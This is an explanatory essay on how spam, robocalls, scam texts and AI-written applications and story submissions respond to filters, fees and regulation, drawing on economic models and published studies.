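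An auction also favors whoever earns the most per viewer, who can be a fraudster. Meta projected internally in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The company later called the estimate rough and too broad. Even if the true share were much lower, paying for a slot would be weak evidence of honesty, so the platform still has to check who is bidding.

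### Cutting off the money

A spammer who sells pills or watches also needs a bank that accepts card payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed up an earlier project in which some of the same researchers had bought non-prescription remedies, software and imitation luxury goods from shops advertised in spam. They used a new prepaid Visa card for each order to trace the bank that received the money. The 76 purchases that left a record went through 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for the sites behind more than 95% of the spam emails.

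Banks are much harder to replace than anything else the spammer uses. A new web address takes minutes and a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks, and the seller may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old one was holding. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines.

In June 2011, Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines, and required banks that signed up such merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. At about the same time, the card networks made it easier for brand owners to act on counterfeits. An owner could buy a fake from a website and report it, and the card network would trace the seller's bank and demand that it act.

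Over two years, McCoy and colleagues tracked 40 organizations that supplied spammers with shops and payment processing. Credit card sales of counterfeit software collapsed after brand owners persistently pursued the sellers. Online pharmacies suffered less, apparently because the effort against them was less careful, but some closed and others turned to riskier payment methods.

The survivors tried to spot test purchases. According to the MIT notes, some demanded photo ID, which also drove away real customers. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes later payment processors that screened orders with fraud-detection software and shared blocklists of suspected testers. Investigators then need new names, cards and addresses, so costs rise for both sides.

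American regulators also take action against payment processors. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, counts 46 federal lawsuits and one administrative action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since 2001. Two of the agency's commissioners, Ferguson and Meador, call processors a crucial link between consumers and merchants and want to stop foreign scammers from using them.

Payment blocks work only against messages that lead to a card payment. A phishing email that steals a password doesn't need a merchant account, and neither does a campaign text or a fake supplier asking for a bank transfer.

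### Taking down a botnet

In March 2011, Microsoft obtained a court order and had the servers that controlled the Rustock botnet seized. Email spam fell by a third. The hijacked computers were still infected, but nobody could send them instructions.

The MIT notes put the price of infecting a computer with malicious software at about ten cents in the United States and one cent in Asia. At those prices, a new botnet of a million machines costs $10,000 to $100,000. Its owner can also have the computers pass instructions to one another, leaving no central server to seize. Takedowns are therefore only temporarily effective, and they matter less for tailored fraud, since someone writing to 5,000 people can send the emails from a few ordinary accounts.

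### Proving who sent a message

The original design of email lets senders put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now make this harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each email with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain the reader sees, and lets the owner tell receiving servers to deliver, set aside or reject mail that fails.

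Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 emails a day to Gmail users to authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC. These senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click and keep spam reports below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft did so in 2025. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024.

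But a fraudster can register a domain that resembles a bank's and set up all three standards correctly. The checks then confirm only that the email came from the fraudster's domain, not that anyone wants it.

Authentication mainly makes sender reputation more reliable. It makes lists of trusted senders useful by stopping others from forging their addresses. Blocked senders can still evade blocklists by buying a new domain for about $10, or a tenth of a cent per email over 10,000 emails. Mail providers therefore treat new domains with suspicion until they have a record. Loder and colleagues cite a 2001 paper showing that any open system with cheap identities has to make newcomers "pay their dues" in this way. This burden also falls on honest newcomers, who have no record to lose or sell.

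Telephone companies have a similar system, called STIR/SHAKEN, which large American carriers had to adopt by mid-2021. The caller's phone company signs each call and states how sure it is that the caller may use that number. The top rating means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. Signatures are lost when a call passes through older parts of the network, and a telemarketer who legitimately rents a number also gets the top rating.

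### One account per person

Websites often make new users solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In the mid-2010s a spammer could get one solved for about a tenth of a cent, mostly by low-paid workers, according to the MIT notes. An honest user who spends ten seconds on it loses about 5.6 cents' worth of time at $20 an hour, or 56 times as much. Software can now recognize the pictures in CAPTCHAs, which lowers the spammer's cost further without saving honest users any time.

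A CAPTCHA on every email would end most bulk spam, even at a tenth of a cent per solution, but honest users would not put up with it. Websites usually require one only at sign-up or when an account looks suspicious, so a spammer can spread its cost over many messages.

Fake accounts are cheap. Lecture slides from ICIR, an internet research center in Berkeley, describe how researchers bought 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers for about $5,000, or four cents each. The researchers learned to recognize each seller's accounts, and Twitter used this to suspend millions. Right afterward, 90% of newly bought accounts had been suspended by the time they arrived, which raised the cost of a working one to about 42 cents. Two weeks later, only 50% were suspended on arrival, and the cost had fallen to about eight cents.

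Personhood credentials are meant to make such accounts much scarcer. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them one digital credential, which they can use to open one account per website. The best-known project, World, scans people's irises. Other proposals rely on passports or national ID cards. Cryptography can let a website verify that a visitor holds a valid credential without learning who they are or whether they have an account elsewhere.

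If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $200,000, compared with about $400 at the Twitter price. Faking popularity on social media would become far more expensive. The higher price would do less against tailored fraud, where one account can reach thousands of people, and it can't stop a real person from pasting in AI text.

Critics object that a leaked database of irises or passports would be dangerous, because nobody can replace an iris. Kenya suspended World's operations in 2023, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data. People without documents could lose access to websites, and dissidents and whistleblowers would have to trust the system to hide their names. Supporters reply that a website can require the credential only from accounts that want to reach many strangers, that several competing issuers can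 coexist, and that the likely alternative is showing ID to every website. The cryptography protects people's privacy from websites better than from issuers, which still have to examine a face or passport.

Stamps and deposits raise a smaller privacy problem. Loder and colleagues point out that a government could tax only messages between strangers if it knew who already knew whom. With deposits, readers keep their own lists of the people they know.

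### Laws that require labels

Labels raise the sender's cost only if they make people less responsive. Governments have adopted labeling rules even though experiments on whether labels do this have had mixed results.

| Place | Main rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| China, since September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden marks on AI text, images, audio and video | Little of what people see online |
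| European Union, from August 2026 | Companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI and label deepfakes; AI generators must mark their output | Visible labels on most text, unless it informs the public on matters of public interest and no person has reviewed it |
| California, from August 2026 | Large AI providers must mark images, audio and video and offer a tool to detect them | Text |

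The European Union gave AI generators already on the market extra time to add the marks. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers need consent before using them in automated calls.

The European and Californian rules therefore mostly don't cover sales emails and cover letters, which cost the least to produce. A hidden mark in a picture survives some copying, but rewording a paragraph usually removes any mark in it. Fraudsters can also download a model and run it without marks, so labels will mostly appear on the work of people who obey the law.

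### What the charges cost honest senders

All of these checks except the deposit take almost none of the reader's time. A computer verifies each puzzle or signature in a fraction of a second. Tracing a shop's bank takes a test purchase and some paperwork, but the work grows with the number of shops rather than the number of emails, and one shop may be behind a hundred million emails. A deposit requires the reader to look at the message and decide what to do with the money, though it pays them for the trouble.

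Senders get around these measures by using other people's resources. Puzzles fail when senders solve them on hijacked computers, and authentication doesn't help when the mail comes from a stolen account with a good record. Payment blocks have held up best, because a seller who loses a bank has to find another, and replacements are scarce and expensive. Charging money also has an advantage over puzzles, even when thieves use their victims' accounts, because people notice a bill sooner than a slow computer.

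Payment blocks can also suppress lawful speech. Boise State Public Radio's *Credit Cards Under Pressure To Police Online Expression* (2013) reports that card companies decided to stop processing payments for websites that publish police mug shots and charge people to remove them. MasterCard had also dropped an antisemitic organization under pressure from advocacy groups. The same companies could drop less objectionable customers. *Revenue Chokepoints* warns that payment blocks may cut off lawful websites, by accident or on purpose, and that Visa, MasterCard and PayPal are hard to replace.

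Charging senders shuts out people with little money, however valuable their messages are. A $5 stamp would return tailored pitches to roughly their old cost, but a job seeker writing to 50 firms would pay $250. Application fees have the same drawback. A deposit is easier on the job seeker because the firms can return it, but she would still need $250 to spare until they did.

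## How senders move between channels

A good filter in one channel can crowd another, because the senders it keeps out can switch. A job seeker who can't spare $250 for deposits, for example, can still telephone the firms. Senders compare channels by what one more message would earn in each, after its cost. If texts earn more than emails, some senders switch to texts, which makes texts more crowded and email less so. The switching stops when one more message earns the same in both, after costs.

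### Two channels and one filter

Suppose the senders who write to a typical person have enough staff for 1,000 messages a year, which they divide between email and texts. If *x* messages arrive in a channel during the year, each of them earns

1,000/(100 + *x*) cents

This invented formula gives nearly 10 cents per message when very few messages arrive and 5 cents when 100 do. With no filter, senders split their messages evenly, and each message earns 1,000/600, or about 1.67 cents.

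Mail providers then install a filter that lets through one email in ten. If senders changed nothing, 50 emails would arrive and each email sent would earn 0.1 × 1,000/150, or 0.67 cents, while a text would still earn 1.67 cents. So senders move to texts until they are sending 950 texts and 50 emails. A text then earns 1,000/1,050, or 0.95 cents. The five emails that arrive earn 9.5 cents each, so the average email sent also earns 0.95 cents. The person now receives 955 messages instead of 1,000, even though the filter blocks 90% of email.

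The messages moved because the senders had only 1,000 to send. If software writes the messages and handles the replies, anyone can send another message for, say, half a cent. Senders then keep adding messages to each channel until a message there earns only half a cent, regardless of what happens in the other.

| Case | Emails sent | Emails that arrive | Texts | Total that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
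| Staff for 1,000 messages, no filter | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Staff for 1,000 messages, email filter | 50 | 5 | 950 | 955 |
| Unlimited messages at 0.5 cents, no filter | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| Unlimited messages at 0.5 cents, email filter | 1,000 | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

In the last two rows, the filter doesn't move any messages into texts, because the text channel was already full. It cuts what the person receives by nearly half, but the person still gets twice as much as when senders needed staff.

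Most real senders fall somewhere between these cases. A call center with forty human agents has to choose which channels to assign them to, while the owner of a botnet hardly has to choose at all. AI agents reduce the call center's need to choose, so AI will probably add messages to every channel more than it moves them between channels.

### Usenet and the doorstep

Usenet was a network of public discussion groups shared across thousands of computers, with no owner to limit what people posted. In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two immigration lawyers in Arizona, posted an advertisement about the American green card lottery to more than 5,000 groups. Posting cost them almost nothing, and they later claimed it brought in $100,000 in new business.

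Others copied the early Usenet spammers. Volunteers wrote programs that deleted mass postings, and some newsgroups appointed moderators to approve every message. Many users left for mailing lists, and later for websites whose owners could close a spammer's account. They left partly because of spam, but also because the web was easier to use and Usenet had filled up with pirated files.

Advertisers followed Usenet users to their email inboxes. *Consumer Privacy and Marketing Avoidance* (Hann, Hui and colleagues, 2008) describes a 2002 experiment in which FTC investigators planted 250 email addresses around the internet. Spam reached 86% of the addresses posted in Usenet newsgroups, compared with half of those on free personal web pages and 9% of those in membership directories.

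Door-to-door selling declined without any filter or much crowding, because fewer people were home during the day. About 34% of American women had or were seeking paid work in 1950, and about 60% in 2000. If the share of doors that open falls from 80% to 50%, a seller has to walk 60% longer for each conversation. Many of the women who might have sold cosmetics or brushes had also found other jobs, so sellers were harder to hire.

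Companies that had sold door to door moved to the telephone, which people answered in the evening, and to workplaces, where Avon's representatives sold to colleagues. Encyclopaedia Britannica gave up its American door-to-door sales force in 1996, though cheap encyclopedias on CD-ROM had also ruined its sales. Door-to-door selling survives for products with a high profit per sale, such as solar panels and home security, as the break-even formula predicts.

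### What Do Not Call did

By the early 2000s, American households were getting so many sales calls at dinner time that the government let them opt out. The National Do Not Call Registry opened on June 27, 2003. Starting October 1, telemarketers had to stop calling the first people who had signed up.

The National Do Not Call Registry worked on companies that obey the law. The 2009 *Economic Report of the President* cites a survey, taken within a year of the registry's launch, in which people who registered said their sales calls had dropped from 30 a month to six. According to the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), the list held 259 million numbers by September 2025, and sellers must remove new ones from their call lists at least every 31 days. The number of organizations that consult the registry fell from 12,107 in fiscal year 2021 to 9,725 in 2025, which may mean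 that fewer lawful businesses make cold calls. Charities, political campaigns and pollsters are exempt.

When some people opt out of calls, telemarketers could call others more, as the earlier model predicts when the people who opt out are the least likely to buy. Hann and colleagues find that this happens with concealment, such as an unlisted number, but not with deflection, such as a device that screens calls. If 50 of 100 households conceal themselves and none of them would ever have bought, a call is worth twice as much on average, and sellers with low enough calling costs make more calls to the rest. If the 50 screen their calls instead, the seller's revenue doesn't change, so other people get no extra calls. Deflection is therefore better in the model. However, the model has only one channel, so it doesn't cover sellers who switch to post or texts.

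Goh, Hui and Png, in *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, found evidence of these extra calls. In markets where 1% more people signed up in the first wave, 3.1% more signed up after enforcement began. According to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2017), the researchers concluded that the extra calls drove some of the remaining people to register too. They inferred the extra calls from registration counts, though they also tested other explanations, such as people copying their neighbors.

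It is harder to tell whether sellers left the telephone for other channels. American households received a flood of credit card offers by post in 2005, two years after the registry took effect. That looks like migration, but lending was also booming, and banks would have mailed more offers anyway.

### Robocalls fill the gap

Internet calling became cheap while lawful telemarketers were giving up on registered numbers. A single computer could place thousands of calls at once from another country, play a recording to whoever answered and display a false number. Since 2009, American rules have banned recorded sales calls to anyone who hasn't agreed to them in writing, whether or not their number is registered. Most of the callers who remained were people who ignored the law.

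The FTC's complaint records show the pattern. Consumers report the calls themselves and the agency does not verify the reports.

| Fiscal year | All complaints | About robocalls | About live callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million | 1.10 million |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million | 0.89 million |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million | 0.73 million |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million | 0.76 million |
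| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million | 0.80 million |

Complaints about robocalls rose by 46% in the last year but remain well below their 2017 peak, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). The FTC reports that debt reduction schemes were the most common topic.

The number of calls hardly fell, so the drop in complaints doesn't mean that callers have left. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports estimates by YouMail, a company that sells call protection, that Americans received roughly 50 to 55 billion robocalls in each of the past five years, including 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. By those estimates, about one robocall in 15,000 led to a complaint in 2021, compared with one in 48,000 in 2024. Phone companies now block or label more calls, and fewer people answer unknown numbers, which may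 explain part of the drop. People may also have stopped believing that complaining helps.

YouMail estimates that there were 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, up more than 15% from a low point in October 2025 (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). The total for the twelve months to July was still 48.7 billion, the lowest since September 2022. YouMail extrapolates from calls to its own customers, who presumably signed up because they got a lot of junk calls, so its figures are more reliable for the trend than for the total number of calls.

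Regulators have shifted from targeting individual callers to targeting the companies that carry their calls. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted on November 19 to stop several Chinese telecom firms from getting American phone numbers directly. Blocking single numbers achieves little. One campaign in July made more than 40 million calls from thousands of different numbers, offering "pre-approved" loans of up to $45,000. Caller authentication makes false numbers harder to use, but a robocaller can still rent real ones.

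### The move to texts

Text messages suit senders whose phone calls no longer get answered. People can read a text without deciding whether to pick up, and American phone plans no longer make texting expensive. The law is looser too. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1991 law on automatic dialing covers only equipment that generates numbers at random or in sequence, so it usually doesn't apply to a campaign that texts people from a list of voters.

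Campaigns have made heavy use of text messages. *Political texts are surging in 2026* (Mesmer, 2026) puts the number of political texts in the tens of billions, and *Political text messages* (Mesmer, 2026) reports record volumes on the eve of the November elections. Even 20 billion would be about 75 texts for every American adult.

Fraudsters also use both calls and texts. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reports that Americans received 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025 and lost $2 billion to them, or nearly seven cents per message. The Storm botnet's pharmacy emails earned less than a thousandth of a cent each, so criminals have an obvious reason to prefer the phone. The average includes a few huge losses, though, and an additional scam text probably earns little more than it costs to send. Because the total combines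 calls and texts, we can't tell from it whether one is replacing the other.

Jessica Alter, co-founder of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, says in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Alter says texting can still raise turnout, but AI shouldn't be used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

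### Phones that screen strangers

In September 2025, Apple's iOS 26 update let iPhones ask unknown callers for their name before ringing and added a separate folder for texts from unknown senders. Android phones already had similar tools.

Political fundraisers objected before Apple's update came out. The National Republican Senatorial Committee warned in a July memo that it could lose more than $25 million because people rarely look in a folder of unknown senders, according to Campaigns & Elections' *NRSC: Apple Update Could Cost Republicans Millions of Dollars*. On the Democratic side, traindems' *Diversifying Your Outreach Strategy* advised campaigns to spread their outreach across several channels, which is a practical application of the equal-return rule.

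The loss does not seem to have happened, at least at first. Six months later, Nicole Schlinger, the founder of the Republican phone vendor CampaignHQ, wrote in Campaigns & Elections' *What iOS 26 Actually Means for Campaign Calls and Texts* that reply and opt-out rates for texts had not changed, and neither had the share of voters reached by live calls. Her firm sells these services and has reason to reassure customers, just as fundraisers had reason to sound the alarm. But both accounts make sense if few people use the new tools, which are off by default. In September 2026 the FCC was still publishing guides to turning on call screening through phones and carriers, according to WBAP's *Illegal Robocalls Still Hit Billions A Year* (2026).

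Schlinger's figures also show how much live calling now depends on voicemail. Callers reached 75% of mobile phones when they counted voicemail and 35% when they didn't. In campaigns that connect voters to their lawmakers, only 6.5% of attempts got a live answer.

Another of the firm's products puts a message into voicemail without ringing the phone, and succeeds 68% of the time. Schlinger recommends it partly because the message appears on the lock screen on a separate, "less crowded" line from texts and isn't subject to the opt-out rules for texts. That line will soon become crowded if every campaign takes this advice. A live caller leaves the message, probably because the FCC ruled in 2022 that recorded voicemails of this kind need the same consent as robocalls.

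Screening will matter more if phone makers turn it on for everyone. The numerical example suggests that if texting firms kept the same staff, a strong filter on texts would push them to voicemail, messaging apps and door-to-door visits, and that only people whom strangers couldn't reach through another channel would benefit.

### Closed channels

Receivers can also move to places where strangers can't reach them. Some people answer calls only from their contacts. Others talk mostly in group chats or join communities that require an invitation.

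The evidence that people are moving is only suggestive. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2019 that private messages, disappearing posts and small groups were the fastest-growing kinds of online communication. Figures Meta presented in a 2025 antitrust trial showed that the share of time users spent looking at friends' posts fell over two years from 22% to 17% on Facebook and from 11% to 7% on Instagram. Friends moving their conversations to group chats could explain the decline, but so could Meta filling the feeds with recommended videos. The evidence for a return to meeting in person is mostly anecdotal.

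Senders follow people into closed channels when they can. Meta reported closing 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centers in the first half of 2025. However, the company that owns WhatsApp can limit volume. In 2020 WhatsApp began letting people pass on much-forwarded messages to only one chat at a time, and said that such forwards fell by 70%.

Closed channels block many wanted messages. According to YouMail, 1.56 billion of the 4.35 billion American robocalls in July 2026 were notifications and 630 million were payment reminders. Blocking every unknown number stops about as many of these calls as it does sales pitches and scams. A clinic can ask its patients to save its number, but a hospital calling about an injured relative has no chance to ask beforehand.

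When strangers need an introduction, people with few connections lose the most and well-connected people lose almost nothing. A person with 500 contacts who each know 500 others can reach up to 250,000 people through one introduction, while a recent immigrant with 20 such contacts can reach up to 10,000. First-time candidates, new businesses and pollsters are in the same position as the immigrant, and pollsters' response rates had already collapsed on the telephone.

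### AI callers

AI voice agents can now hold a sales conversation, so a telemarketer no longer has to pay wages for each call. At an answer rate of 6.5%, a caller has to dial about 15 numbers for each conversation. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, that is nearly eight minutes of waiting, or $2.56 in wages at $20 an hour. Call centers have long used dialing software to cut this waiting time, but they still needed people to hold the conversations. With AI agents, telemarketers can also call people who are worth less than $2.56 to reach.

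Recorded calls are easier to screen than interactive ones. The iPhone asks callers for their name and reason for calling, which stops recordings, but an AI agent can answer.

The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices requires US callers to get consent before using them, and that consent must be in writing for sales calls to mobile phones. People can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law on purpose, so 100,000 calls could cost a company $50 million. The ruling came a few weeks after a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The consultant behind it paid $150 for the recording and was fined $6 million.

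The ruling doesn't cover texts or AI agents that answer when a customer calls. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that judges don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so they could decide differently about AI, though it is hard to see how a synthetic voice wouldn't count as artificial. The ruling also won't stop callers abroad who already ignore the robocall rules.

Using an AI voice to call strangers therefore carries a large legal risk for a company that obeys the law, while using AI to write texts to the same people carries much less. As one would expect, the campaigns described earlier used AI for texts.

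### Migration or growth?

Measured volumes don't show a surge in AI calls yet. Robocalls have risen since October 2025, but only back to their July 2025 level. Complaints about live callers rose 10% between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, less than complaints about robocalls. But neither source counts AI calls separately. People who fill in the FTC's form choose between a robocall and a live caller, and they could report an AI that holds a conversation as either.

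The figures also don't show that texts replaced calls, since robocalls stayed between 50 and 55 billion a year while campaigns sent record numbers of texts. This pattern looks more like the lower half of the numerical example, in which senders fill every channel, than the upper half. However, an election year would have produced a surge in political texts anyway, and different organizations counted the calls and texts by different methods.

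Tracking the same senders across channels would give better data. Investigators could match the web links, phone numbers and scripts in calls, texts and emails to see whether a loan scam that loses its phone lines turns up in texts the next week. A rise in texts from senders who had never used the phone would point to growth rather than movement between channels.

An experiment could better show whether screening texts pushes senders into other channels. It would have to compare cities rather than individuals, because senders hardly notice when one person turns on screening. A phone company would turn on text screening by default for everyone in some cities, leave it off in others, and count the calls, emails and voicemails that arrive in both groups. If these rise only in the screened cities, the filter has pushed messages into those channels. If they rise equally everywhere, the extra messages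 would have come without the filter.

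## Job applications, submissions and public comments

Some channels exist to hear from strangers, so they can't shut strangers out. Employers advertise jobs, magazines ask for stories, software projects ask people to report flaws, and government agencies ask the public about proposed rules. None of them used to need much of a filter, because writing something worth reading took hours. Few people did it without a good reason, and a small staff could read whatever arrived.

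### Why a tailored letter used to work

A costly signal is a message that is informative because it takes effort that weaker or less interested senders would not spend. The economist Michael Spence worked out the theory in 1973, using education as the example. The signal has to take more effort for a weak applicant than for a strong one, so high effort alone isn't enough.

Suppose a strong applicant spends $5 worth of effort on each tailored page, because she knows the subject, while a weak applicant spends $15, because he has to look everything up. An employer who thinks an applicant is strong makes an offer worth $30 more. Two pages would take $30 of the weak applicant's effort, which is all he could gain, so he sends a form letter. The strong applicant writes two pages for $10 of effort and gains $20 overall. The employer can tell them apart by the two pages, even if the pages contain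 nothing else of use.

If an LLM can write a two-page application letter for a cent and nobody has to check it, strong and weak applicants both send one. The letters then don't help the employer tell them apart. If 40% of applicants are strong, each letter has a 40% chance of coming from a strong applicant.

In practice, applicants still have to check and correct the draft. Suppose this costs the strong applicant $1 a page and the weak one $1.50. If the gain from looking strong is *G*, and a page costs the strong applicant *s* and the weak one *w*, then

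pages needed to put off the weak applicant = *G*/*w*

strong applicant's total cost = *G* × *s*/*w*

The weak applicant now gives up only at 20 pages, and sending 20 pages costs the strong applicant $20, twice what she spent before AI. Her total cost depends on the ratio of her cost per page to the weak applicant's, which AI has raised from one third to two thirds. The employer also has ten times as much to read.

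*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a market where AI companies choose what help to sell and at what price. In this model, AI help can make things worse overall even when employers can still tell exactly which applicants are strong, because strong applicants have to produce so much more to prove it.

Vaccari's model also includes evidence that AI can't produce, such as a supervised work trial, where strong applicants have a bigger advantage. Suppose a trial costs the weak applicant $30 of effort and the strong one $6. That beats even the old two-page letter, but employers can supervise only a limited amount of work. If they can manage only half the trial, it costs the weak applicant $15 and the strong one $3. The strong applicant then has to add ten pages, for a total of $13.

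More supervision doesn't always help employers. In the model, a single AI company may respond by selling to weak applicants instead of strong ones, and both kinds then send the same thing. If several companies sell the same technology, competition pushes the price down to cost, and employers can tell applicants apart. These theoretical results depend on cost differences that Vaccari assumes rather than measures.

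### What employers paid for a tailored proposal

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal. Its data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

They had an LLM compare each proposal with the job post on nine criteria, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five criteria were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details and understood how hard the task was. The other four were general ones, such as grammar and relevant experience. The score was

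(18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

which runs from 0 to 18. A proposal that was almost a copy of another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. On a small sample, the LLM's scores differed from a human grader's no more than two human graders' scores differed from each other.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated, in dollars, how much employers valued a better proposal. Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as lowering the bid by about $26. From late March 2024, the same increase was worth about $15, or $11 after allowing for use of the site's own AI writing tool.

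That comparison understates the fall because scores had become more spread out, so one standard deviation was a bigger improvement than before. The paper's estimates imply that one point was worth about $9.20 before and $3.30 after, a drop of nearly two thirds.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered (estimate) | 12 | 17 |
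| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of one more point | $9.20 | $3.30 |
| Share of applications from people never hired on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |

The scores and their value in the second column come from the period after March 26, 2024. The other figures cover the whole period after ChatGPT's release. Employers considered five more applications per job than before and passed over about 46, up from 17.

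Before ChatGPT, workers on a freelancing site who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, and higher scores predicted that the worker would finish the job well. Later, among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took the least time scored highest. Scores also stopped predicting who would finish the job.

To isolate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but with proposals that revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Other information on the site, such as a worker's reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Better workers tend to charge more, so they lose jobs when employers choose by price. Wages fell by 5%, but the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, because employers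 got worse workers for less money and nobody spent time on proposals.

The simulation shows an extreme case, because real employers still paid something for tailoring in 2024. They also don't seem to have started choosing on price alone. The lowest bidder won 16% of the jobs awarded after ChatGPT's release, compared with 24% before, though any one bidder has worse odds when twice as many apply.

The number of applications per job on Freelancer.com doubled even though the site limited how many each member could send. According to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), free members could send six a month, while a plan costing $8.95 allowed 100, or about nine cents each.

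### Who gains from the help

Cui and colleagues analyzed 5 million proposals to study the site's AI writing tool, which launched in April 2023. Workers used the tool for 17% of the proposals. It seems to have raised an applicant's chance of being contacted by an employer from about 7% by 3.6 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise and the benefit faded after two months. The weakest writers' proposals improved the most.

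Over the whole market, the correlation between tailoring and getting contacted fell by 51%, and the correlation with getting an offer fell by 79%. Past reviews, which newcomers don't have, became more predictive of who got contacted, though only by 5%. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* describes a theoretical model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which the same shift leads firms to reject good inexperienced applicants.

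Results differ for traditional jobs. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 Dutch university students write cover letters to four large companies in 2024, and gave some of the students ChatGPT. The companies' recruiters, who didn't know about the experiment, rated the ChatGPT group's letters higher, especially those of weaker applicants. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the ChatGPT group. They cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation, and ChatGPT improved neither. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters had AI help.

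The students used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Current models would probably write a more convincing paragraph about motivation, at least if the applicant gives them true information to work with.

In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argued that AI can hide skill or reveal it, depending on who gains most. For example, a strong applicant's letter might score 7 out of 10 without AI and a weak applicant's 4. If AI adds one point to the strong letter and four to the weak one, both score 8 and the employer can't tell them apart. If it adds three points to the strong letter and one to the weak one, the gap widens to five points, and the employer should want everyone to use AI. Cowgill thinks the second case is more likely for tasks with no ceiling, such as art, where a trained artist can describe what to make.

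In a 2023 experiment by Cowgill and two co-authors, participants pitched themselves for a job they had experience in and for one they didn't, then used ChatGPT to improve their pitches. Recruiters who knew about the AI help were 4% to 9% less accurate at spotting the real experts, because the weak pitches had improved much more than the strong ones. Fradkin objected that people paid to take part in an online study aren't real applicants, so the size of the effect shouldn't be taken literally.

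Employers can replace cover letters with things that are harder to fake. Galdin suggests live conversations, tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* These methods take time. Some openings draw 250 or more candidates, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *ai is killing the cover letter*, and spending 20 minutes with each of 250 would take 83 hours. An AI interviewer could spare recruiters most of that work. In an experiment with 70,000 applicants, summarized in BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market*, interviews by an AI voice agent led to 12% more job offers and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days than interviews by human recruiters.

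### Stories

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, pays 12 cents a word and lets anyone submit stories. Before ChatGPT, it banned fewer than 20 senders a month for spam, judging by a graph that a reader describes in Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023). The number rose to 50 in December 2022, about 115 in January and nearly 350 partway through February. Willison (2023) reports that by then spam made up 38% of the month's submissions, and that it hit magazines hardest if they paid well and never closed to submissions.

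The break-even formula shows why. At the price given earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra would write a 5,000-word story for about 27 cents, and the magazine would pay $600 if it accepted the story. A sender would break even with one acceptance in about 2,200 submissions.

Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, closed submissions in February 2023 and reopened them in March. An automated check now sends suspicious stories to a separate queue. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* and earlier posts, describes this as a way to relieve pressure, not save time. The magazine's volunteer readers see only the main queue. Clarke reads every suspicious story himself, bans the sender only when he is certain, and returns misjudged stories to the main queue. The magazine has published some of these stories. The check can delay an honest author's story by hours or, at worst, a couple of weeks.

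The magazine received 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting those that led to bans. That was about 130 more a month than in 2024, and the number of suspicious stories rose by about the same amount, so AI could account for all of the growth. The early waves of AI submissions were fully generated and came from abroad. Recent ones are often partly generated, and more come from the United States than from any other country. Clarke accepts the extra work to keep the magazine open to unknown writers.

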